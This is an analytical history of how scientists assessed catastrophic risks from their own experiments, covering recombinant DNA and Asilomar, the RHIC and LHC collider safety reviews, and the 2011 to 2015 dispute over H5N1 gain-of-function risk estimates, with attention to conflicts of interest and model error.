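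Ethical questions arose even when scientists kept to technical ones. At an earlier safety meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research. Even if five or ten people died, he said, this might be "a small price" for the lives the research would save. Virologists could estimate the number of deaths, but they had no special authority to decide whether those deaths were acceptable, especially if some of the dead would be cleaners or neighbours.

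Molecular biologists could reply that nobody can settle every question about a technology in three and a half days. They could also argue that eugenics had little to do with plasmids in a test tube, although some leading geneticists had themselves linked the two subjects. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt (2025) traces how scientists such as Hermann Muller promoted human cloning and the genetic improvement of humanity in the 1960s. When members of the public voiced fears about these ideas a decade later, molecular biologists dismissed them as fiction.

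The commercial interests were less visible at the time. On June 24, 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared with Cohen's and Boyer's signatures, Cohen gave Stanford's licensing office a formal description of their invention. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the pause. Berg knew about the patent application by the time of the Asilomar meeting and, according to Cobb's research as cited by Yi, feared that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Most participants did not know about it. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at the meeting and recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

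The patent was a conflict of interest, but it does not explain why the two men signed the letter, since inventors who hope for licence fees have reason to want their technology to look safe. The patent gives more reason to doubt what insiders said later, when they argued for looser rules. By then laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After learning of the breach, his colleagues kept working with the resulting bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists there.

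The reassuring evidence arrived during the same years as the insulin race and several bills in Congress to regulate the research, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the relaxation. The signatory who announced a change of mind in October 1977 did so in a letter opposing one of the bills. In December 1979 a member of the NIH's advisory committee complained to the NIH's director that colleagues were under such pressure to grant exemptions that they accepted hearsay as fact. His example was a plan to ship cloned pieces of the foot-and-mouth virus from Plum Island, a secure government laboratory off New York, to Genentech in California. The experts behind the plan had not mentioned that the disease had broken out beside the laboratory the year before. Krimsky, a lay member of the committee, raised the outbreak only after the vote.

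James Watson, the other discoverer of the structure of DNA, fits the favourable reading badly. He signed the Berg letter in July 1974, but at Asilomar seven months later he opposed both the pause and any joint declaration. He later said publicly that he regretted signing. Watson turned out to be closer to the truth about K-12 than his more cautious colleagues, but that does not show why he changed his mind. He did so two years before Falmouth and at least three before the polyoma experiments, so neither can have been the reason. He may have thought harder about the biology and concluded that ordinary tumour viruses were the greater danger. His position as director of Cold Spring Harbor may also have influenced him, since the pause and the rules that followed would hold up research there.

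The Asilomar model of self-regulation has outlasted the rules. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the model is the meeting's real legacy, and that people now treat it as a precedent to copy. Scheffler points to local regulation as a different legacy. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules on recombinant DNA, and biotechnology companies had come to value them because clear rules made it easier to raise money and build. If so, Wright and her critics may both have been wrong to assume that scientists and companies always gain from light regulation. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they put biological weapons on the agenda, along with newer worries such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

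### What fifty years without a disaster can show

Scientists who wanted looser rules often cited the safety record, which by about 1978 included more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. That record could rule out only fairly large risks. If each investigation had a 1.2% chance of causing visible harm, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 250 investigations. Biologists have since done far more of this work, and manufacturers grow engineered bacteria in huge tanks, so the record now rules out much smaller risks for the kinds of experiment people do.

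But the early record comes from a period when scientists avoided the experiments they most feared and took precautions with many of the others. It shows that the work was fairly safe under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without them. Failures of containment are more informative. On June 4, 1982, a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen in Cambridge poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, nearly twice the Asilomar statement's ten-litre threshold for large-scale work. Biogen said that the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers.

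Harm can also go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Berg's staff did not know they had been exposed to SV40 until he had their blood tested. If one of them had developed cancer twenty years later, a doctor would have had little reason to suspect a virus from an old job.

The studies of K-12 and polyoma are stronger evidence than the lack of accidents, just as physicists had learned more from measurements of nitrogen than from the Trinity test. They indicate that the most frightening possibility of 1974, an epidemic started by a laboratory strain with a foreign gene, was far less likely than the signatories had feared. The pause was not a mistake for that reason, since nobody had done the experiments in 1974 and the signatories were asking for time to do them. They expected that their estimates might fall, and the Asilomar statement says that many of the hazards might prove less serious or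 less probable than they seemed.

All of this evidence concerns accidents rather than deliberate misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. Soon after the meeting, an American arms-control official told Baltimore, who had said publicly that a treaty would be a good idea, that this one also covered newly developed weapons. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, had already begun a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and continued it after the treaty took effect.

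## Particle physicists and the safety of colliders, 1999 to 2008

Molecular biologists could test Pollack's fear by feeding altered bacteria to mice. Physicists who had to defend a new particle collider in 1999 could not run a similar small trial, because the accident people feared would have destroyed the Earth. They looked instead for natural events that resembled the experiment and checked whether any had caused a disaster.

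The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was designed to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The collisions would free the quarks inside the nuclei's protons and neutrons, recreating the matter that filled the universe in its first microsecond. After *Scientific American* described the plan in March 1999, a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to ask whether RHIC might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, lumps of an unknown kind of matter. *The Black Hole Case* notes the irony that Wilczek set off one fear while trying to calm another. By July, when the London *Sunday Times* announced that a "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed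 four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

Black holes needed the least attention. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered a collision with all its energy packed into the smallest plausible space. Even then, gravity would be only about 10⁻²² (one ten-billion-trillionth) times as strong as a black hole requires.

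Vacuum decay would be worse than a black hole. Physicists suspect that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

The reviewers spent most of their time on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wrote that this process would end with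 the Earth reduced to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. A collision would also have to produce such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two. The theory of the forces between quarks was well established, but nobody could solve its equations for objects this complicated, so they wanted evidence that did not depend on theory alone.

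### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, that have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars for billions of years. These collisions provide a very strong argument that a collider would not trigger vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at energies like RHIC's, had happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions destroyed the universe, the group put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

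The reviewers used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets. It has no atmosphere and its soil is rich in iron, so iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface some 10²⁸ times. If one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter. Physicists had used this argument before. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, a committee spent a day and a half in 1978 discussing a similar fear about a Berkeley accelerator, and cited the Moon among its reasons. It summarized its case in a single page, but the laboratory director's office later could not find a copy.

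When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, whatever comes out keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet travelling that fast would almost certainly break apart against other nuclei in the lunar soil before it could stop. At RHIC, however, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. If collisions only make strangelets of this slow kind, the Moon's survival is no evidence that RHIC is safe.

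Dar and colleagues pointed out this gap and found a natural event that avoids it. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as the beams do at RHIC. Any slow strangelets they made would drift in the gas between stars until the gas collapsed into a star, which the strangelets would then consume in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so strangelets can't be destroying stars much more often than that. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or below 1 in 50 million (2 × 10⁻⁸) over RHIC's ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, the limit was a hundred times weaker.

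This argument also relied on assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Adrian Kent (2000), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, set out to find them as a self-appointed devil's advocate. He pointed out that a strangelet might last for a second, long enough to start consuming the Earth but far too short to end up in a star. Hydrogen, the main gas in space, might turn strangelets into something harmless, while the heavier nuclei on Earth made them grow. The Moon argument had a further weakness, because RHIC would collide gold, which is rare both in cosmic rays and in lunar soil. If only gold striking gold could make strangelets, the Moon provided no limit.

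Kent did not think any of this was likely. He objected that a limit of 1 in 50 million is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, so anyone who relies on it must be almost that certain of every assumption. In ordinary research, physicists rightly ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being true, but that habit is a poor guide when being wrong could destroy the planet.

### How small a risk is small enough

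In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues calculated how many dangerous strangelets cosmic rays should have made on the Moon if RHIC was going to make one. Under their less favourable assumptions, the answer was between 10,000 and 50,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

The Moon's survival shows that RHIC was not certain to destroy the Earth, but the calculation was still compatible with a 1 in 10,000 risk to everyone alive. At that level of risk, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one instead of 10,000, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping them all. In a note added in 2015 to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent guessed that the reviewers had ruled out a large risk without realizing they also needed to rule out a small one.

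Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, and the chance of it making at least one would be 63%.

Kent then multiplied each limit by the world's population, about six billion at the time. The table applies his method to the limits from the Moon, as the reviewers later revised them, and to the limits from the stars.

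| Evidence | Main assumption | Upper limit on risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron behaves like gold, and lower energies count | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon | Gold striking iron behaves like gold striking gold, and lower energies count | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron behaves like gold, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Stars | Strangelets make stars explode | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
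| Stars | Strangelets consume stars slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, multiplied by the world's population at the time, also gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that this risk is at least as bad as the certain loss, since people generally prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average. *New Scientist* quoted De Rújula as calling this multiplication "absurd". But insurers and safety regulators routinely multiply the chance of a loss by its size, and it is hard to see why the method should fail when the loss is everyone.

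The figure of 120 comes from the largest risk that the evidence from stars had not ruled out. It is not a forecast, and Kent thought the true risk was small or zero. He was asking whether that evidence alone could reassure the public, as physicists at both laboratories had suggested it could.

For comparison, he used Britain's rules on nuclear waste, which by his reading did not allow a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to six billion people, that rule would require the risk of a global catastrophe to stay below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The main limit from Dar and colleagues was two million times higher. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowered the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²².

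Few human activities could meet such a standard, and Kent accepted that RHIC's benefits might justify some risk, although nobody had defended the collider on that basis. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory, instead compared the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids. They suggested that since an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a much smaller artificial risk might be tolerable. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for arguing that everybody dies of something.

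These are disagreements about values, but physicists and laboratory administrators had developed the criteria that Brookhaven used. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit on risk before anyone proposed an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

### What the reviewers changed

Kent sent his criticisms to Jaffe and colleagues, who revised their paper. They removed the phrase "comfortable margin of error" and tightened their Moon limits tenfold. They also stated that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and thanked Kent for his correspondence. They conceded that there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, because the argument from stars did not cover a short-lived strangelet. Their case for safety now rested on theory, which they still found compelling.

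They gave up part of their argument but stayed just as confident in the conclusion. People do this when they have decided the answer in advance, but also when they have two good arguments and one of them fails. The second explanation has some support here, since they had already claimed in the first version that theory alone ruled out the danger.

The public heard little about the change. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for new approval, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

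### Interested parties

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objected that the four RHIC reviewers had strong motives for making sure the experiments went ahead. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk.

The reviewers had a conflict of interest. Brookhaven's director had commissioned the review, and all four reviewers received research money from the US Department of Energy, which also paid for RHIC. Two of them had a particular interest in strangelets. Jack Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator, and Robert Jaffe had co-written one of the early papers on strange matter, though this work also qualified both men for the review.

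Joseph Kapusta, a nuclear theorist at the University of Minnesota, answered Posner in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. As far as he knew, the two experimenters on the panel had never worked in the same collaboration, and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He also argued that physicists like to challenge one another. Kapusta disclosed his own interests. The Department of Energy had funded nearly all his research, and he had recently joined an experiment at CERN's next collider.

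Events partly supported both men. Physicists did refute one another, as Dar and colleagues found the gap in the Moon argument and Kent found more gaps in theirs. But none of the four reviewers had noticed that their "comfortable margin" allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. That error was in interpreting a risk, which particle physicists do not usually compete to do. The physicist who corrected it had no part in RHIC, although CERN had given him some financial support.

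Rivalry between laboratories was also a weaker check on the reviewers than one might expect. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz all worked at CERN, which, as Johnson points out, could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. But CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide lead nuclei at much higher energies, so a scare about strangelets would have hurt both laboratories. Dar and colleagues nevertheless reported that their method gave a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC than for RHIC. Assuming a similar number of collisions, the method could only limit the risk at the LHC to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. They advised strengthening the argument before the LHC ran. Because this admission went against their own interest, it deserves more trust than their reassurance about RHIC.

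### CERN reviews its own collider

By the time the LHC was nearly ready, black holes had become the main worry. The RHIC reviewers had relied on ordinary gravity, which is far too weak to matter between particles. But some theorists had begun to explore whether space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If it does, gravity could become strong at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Johnson notes that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's original reassurance about black holes. The calculation contained no arithmetical error, but the theory behind it no longer looked complete.

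CERN's management commissioned a safety report from a panel in 2003 and ordered an update in 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) wrote the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They described the 2003 panel as "independent experts" but did not describe themselves that way. Four of the five worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, belonged to an institute in Moscow.

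The physicists first calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe. This comparison also had the problem that a collider can make slower products than cosmic rays do. A black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might move slowly enough to stay.

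Ellis and colleagues expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nearly all physicists accept but nobody has observed. If that theory was wrong, they argued, a black hole made from quarks should still be able to decay back into quarks. If it was stable, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged black holes by now without harm.

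That left black holes that were both stable and neutral. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the remnants of dead stars, are dense enough to stop even these. In the theories where black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would also have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones. In the remaining theories, the Earth would survive for billions of years. Much of this analysis came from a paper that one of the five reviewers, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with another physicist, Steven Giddings, so here too an author was reviewing his own work.

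Ellis and colleagues could assess the risk from strangelets using data that the Brookhaven panel had lacked. Collisions at RHIC produced particles in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which a strangelet would be extremely unlikely to form. LHC collisions would be at least as hot and would provide less of the raw material for strangelets. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported using iron on the Moon as a stand-in for gold.

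These measurements replaced assumptions with data in assessing the LHC's safety, as the Oak Ridge experiments had done for the question of igniting the atmosphere. But physicists obtained the measurements by running RHIC, the machine whose safety had been in doubt. Kent had suggested the more cautious approach of doing theoretical work, and perhaps limited trial runs, before the full experiment.

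### The chance that the argument is wrong

Johnson reports that at a conference in Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, model error is the larger worry. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote down a formula that takes it into account:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it is.

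Suppose an imaginary laboratory calculates that its experiment has a 10⁻⁹ chance of destroying the world. An outsider thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

This total is a thousand times the laboratory's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the laboratory refined its calculation and got 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

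An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues give an example of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody knew about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew the theory but left a reaction out of their model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

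As a rough guide to how often such failures happen, they cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Retraction catches only some errors, but most papers are also checked less carefully than a report on whether an experiment could destroy the world. They also count about thirty steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to exclude.

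In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw that had gone unnoticed in the evidence from cosmic rays. As with the Trinity test, nobody would be alive to observe a failure. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, because astronomers could survive to see a distant star explode but not to see space itself collapse. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

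One objection to the formula is that its last two numbers are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that both are very hard to estimate, particularly the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, raising that risk to 1 in 10 gives a total of about 1 in 10,000, and lowering it to one in a million gives about 2 in a billion. The total can therefore vary 50,000-fold depending on a number nobody knows how to measure. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety also returns people to whatever they had reason to believe without the proof, as the work of Tegmark and Bostrom illustrates, and is not itself evidence of danger. Like Trinity's safe outcome, the colliders' safe record since then can't settle the matter.

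Critics also worried that the formula could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to end the world. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways in which one might cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 report on the LHC should not settle the question, and that people from outside theoretical physics should help to estimate the missing numbers. That seems sensible, because authors are poor judges of how likely they are to be wrong, and physicists have often made the error bars on their own measurements too narrow.

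The formula can't give a trustworthy total, but it shows how to lower the risk that people ought to believe in. Adding a second argument for safety can help far more than making the first number smaller, which has almost no effect. If the imaginary laboratory found another proof of safety, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would fail only once in a million cases, and the total would drop from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. This is why the layers in CERN's case on black holes are worth more than any single calculation. But the gain depends on the arguments failing independently, and Kent had warned that those for RHIC might not. The evidence from the Moon and the stars relied on theories about how strangelets behave, so a mistake in those theories could have undermined both kinds of argument.

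## Virologists and experiments that make viruses more transmissible

Unlike the physicists who reviewed colliders, virologists have accidents to count. American laboratories must tell the government when a worker catches one of the most dangerous microbes, and both sides in a dispute about influenza experiments started from the same seven years of reports. Two critics calculated that a laboratory doing the experiments had up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. A virologist who did such experiments calculated that someone at his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

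### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread reliably from person to person. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount how Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced in September 2011 that his group had made H5N1 contagious among ferrets, which virologists consider the best stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment. Both groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve in nature to cause a human pandemic.

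Experiments expected to make a microbe spread more easily or cause worse disease became known as gain-of-function research. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis for the NIH, describes the ferret studies as the most controversial of their kind. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that the two groups publish their findings without the methods. It later approved publishing revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012.

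In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves. Biologists had paused some recombinant DNA work in 1974, before the Asilomar conference, because they thought it might be dangerous. The influenza researchers defended their work as safe and said they were responding to public debate, so their pause is much weaker evidence of what they believed about the risks.

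The NIH's infectious disease institute had paid for both studies under a single award, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, later wrote that the scientists had worked "under the safest and most secure conditions". Fauci had access to expert advice, but he was also vouching for research his own institute had chosen to fund.

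### The two camps of 2014

In the summer of 2014 the US government disclosed a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and old samples of smallpox virus had turned up in a Food and Drug Administration building. On July 14 a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until after a proper assessment of the risks and benefits. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that incidents with regulated microbes were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. That rate agrees with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019), which counts 749 incidents from 2009 to 2015 and identifies human error as the main cause. Incidents rarely lead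 to infections, however, and laboratories reported only 11 infections between 2004 and 2010.

The group had 18 founding signers, including several former members of the biosecurity advisory board, according to the blog Avian Flu Diary (2014). Their statement appeared the day after the NIH decided to release 11 of the board's members. The NIH had not asked the board to meet for two years.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon published a statement supporting the research. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* quotes its argument that the results of such work "are often unanticipated and accrue over time", which makes it hard to weigh risks against benefits. The same is true of most basic science, so the argument gives no reason to prefer these experiments to safer ones, whose results may be just as surprising.

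Hundreds of scientists signed one statement or the other. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, used 19,257 of the signers' papers to work out their specialities and collaborations. Specialising in virology or immunology predicted support for the research better than specialising in a field such as public health predicted opposition. The supporters belonged to a close-knit community, while the opponents came from many disciplines and had looser ties. Virologists know the safety measures at first hand, but they also had the most to lose from a ban, and either could explain why they tended to support the research.

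The NIH funded scientists on both sides of the dispute. Fouchier declared funding from the European Union and the NIH, and a patent related to influenza research. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who became his main critic, had money from a different NIH institute, though not for these experiments. Lipsitch wanted funders to spend more on other influenza research and on public health, a change that could have benefited epidemiologists.

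In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Lipsitch and a co-author counted more than 250 active NIH projects on these viruses, and the pause affected 18 of them. The pause therefore fell almost entirely on a few laboratories, whose researchers had a much stronger motive to dispute the danger than other virologists did.

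### From four infections to a pandemic

Laboratories have biosafety levels from 1 to 4, and the ferret studies took place at an enhanced version of level 3. To estimate the risk, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two probabilities:

chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

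They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from the government's reports from 2004 to 2010. Workers at biosafety level 3 had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (an average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years), or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection would spread widely, they took a range of 5% to 60% from several models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives between 0.01% and roughly 0.1% per laboratory per year.

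The 0.2% is probably a little low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. The government had not published the number for level 3 alone, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later put level 3's share at about 70% in late 2016. A similar share in the earlier period would raise the rate to 0.28%. Records from level 3 laboratories at the NIH's infectious disease institute gave a higher figure, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every hundred full-time workers.

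Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated how many people an escaped virus could kill. Past influenza pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of people, and the world's population was about seven billion at the time of the estimate. They assumed that the virus would kill from 1% of those infected, if it had become much milder, to 60%, if it stayed as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be. They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and that the expected number of deaths was 2,000 to 1.4 million for each laboratory-year.

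These numbers are inconsistent, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not the reported 2,000. The 2 million should be about 17 million (7 billion × 24% × 1%), and 0.01% of that is 1,700, which is close to 2,000. The upper end should also have been 1.6 billion. The error hardly affects the argument, since the range of expected deaths is still nearly a thousandfold wide, mostly because nobody knew how lethal the virus would be in people.

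Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. For example, most laboratories doing this work had better protection than ordinary level 3, but the experiments might spread to countries with weaker rules. They wanted people without a stake in the outcome to do the full assessment.

### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

In January 2015 Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that averages from other laboratories ignored the precautions in his own, and he adjusted the critics' figures one step at a time. The table shows how much each step lowers the risk for his laboratory, where ten people had access.

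| Adjustment | Basis | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out bacteria | No reported infection involved a virus, so he counted fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 |
| Counting people, not laboratories | Ten people had access, against an average of about 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | Assumption | 10 |
| Vaccinating the staff | Influenza vaccines are about 65% effective | 2.9 |
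| Giving an antiviral drug after an exposure | Early treatment is about 80% effective | 5 |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated people | Assumption, based on several studies | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact at most, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets | Assumption | 2 |

Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. They lower the top of the critics' range from 0.12% a year to 3 in 100 billion, or one event in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible and noted that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

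Fouchier's result was one event in 33 billion years, and he defined the event as an infected worker passing the virus to somebody else. People sometimes describe the event as a pandemic, but he did not say how often such a transmission would lead to one. The definition is a little confusing, because the 5% to 60% he started from was an estimate of worldwide spread.

In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every row. They called the first adjustment statistically invalid because Fouchier had removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of work in bacterial laboratories. He had also treated zero infections as proof that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. By a standard rule, if no events occur in N trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from zero to 3/N. 3/2,044 is about 0.15%, so even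 if every laboratory had worked only on viruses, finding no viral infections would be compatible with a rate nearly as high as the critics' 0.2%.

Fouchier's case for giving credit to his safety measures is stronger. His staff handled the virus through gloves fixed to airtight boxes, and filters cleaned the air twice before it left the building. His laboratory was very likely safer than the average one, and he knew its equipment better than Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, did. But nobody had measured how much safer it was. Fouchier said he assumed it was "at least" 10 times safer, a number Lipsitch and Inglesby called arbitrary. They agreed that the measures deserved some credit and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

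They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the government's reports had already been vaccinated against the microbes they handled, or would have received prompt treatment after a suspected exposure. The 0.2% was therefore largely the rate of infection despite vaccines and drugs.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the risk reductions from several safeguards only works if each safeguard remains as effective when the others have failed. The antiviral drug and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier's factors for them, 5 and 100, multiply to 500. But suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, which is within the 5% to 15% range that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite from a computer model. Workers with unnoticed infections get neither the drug nor the quarantine, so the two measures together can't lower the risk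 more than tenfold, however well they work for everyone else.

Accidents outside the laboratory bypass even more of the safeguards. In three incidents in 2014, CDC staff sent out samples that they wrongly believed were harmless. One contained live anthrax bacteria, one may have contained live Ebola virus, and one was contaminated with dangerous bird flu. The sender's airtight boxes, vaccinations and practice of working in pairs do not protect the people who receive such samples. Fouchier later answered that none of these incidents had infected anyone, so he did not see how they affected his calculation. He was right that they do not raise the count of infections, but they show a way people could be exposed that his calculation leaves out.

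The two sides disagreed most about onward spread, where Fouchier's last three adjustments divide the risk by 20,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that a vaccine and a drug would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not the hundred times Fouchier assumed, and only if both worked against the altered virus. They saw no evidence that quarantine would reduce the risk by the factor of 100 he gave it. They also used the formula for model error that Ord and colleagues had written after the collider dispute. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 0.01% a year, then the total risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure.

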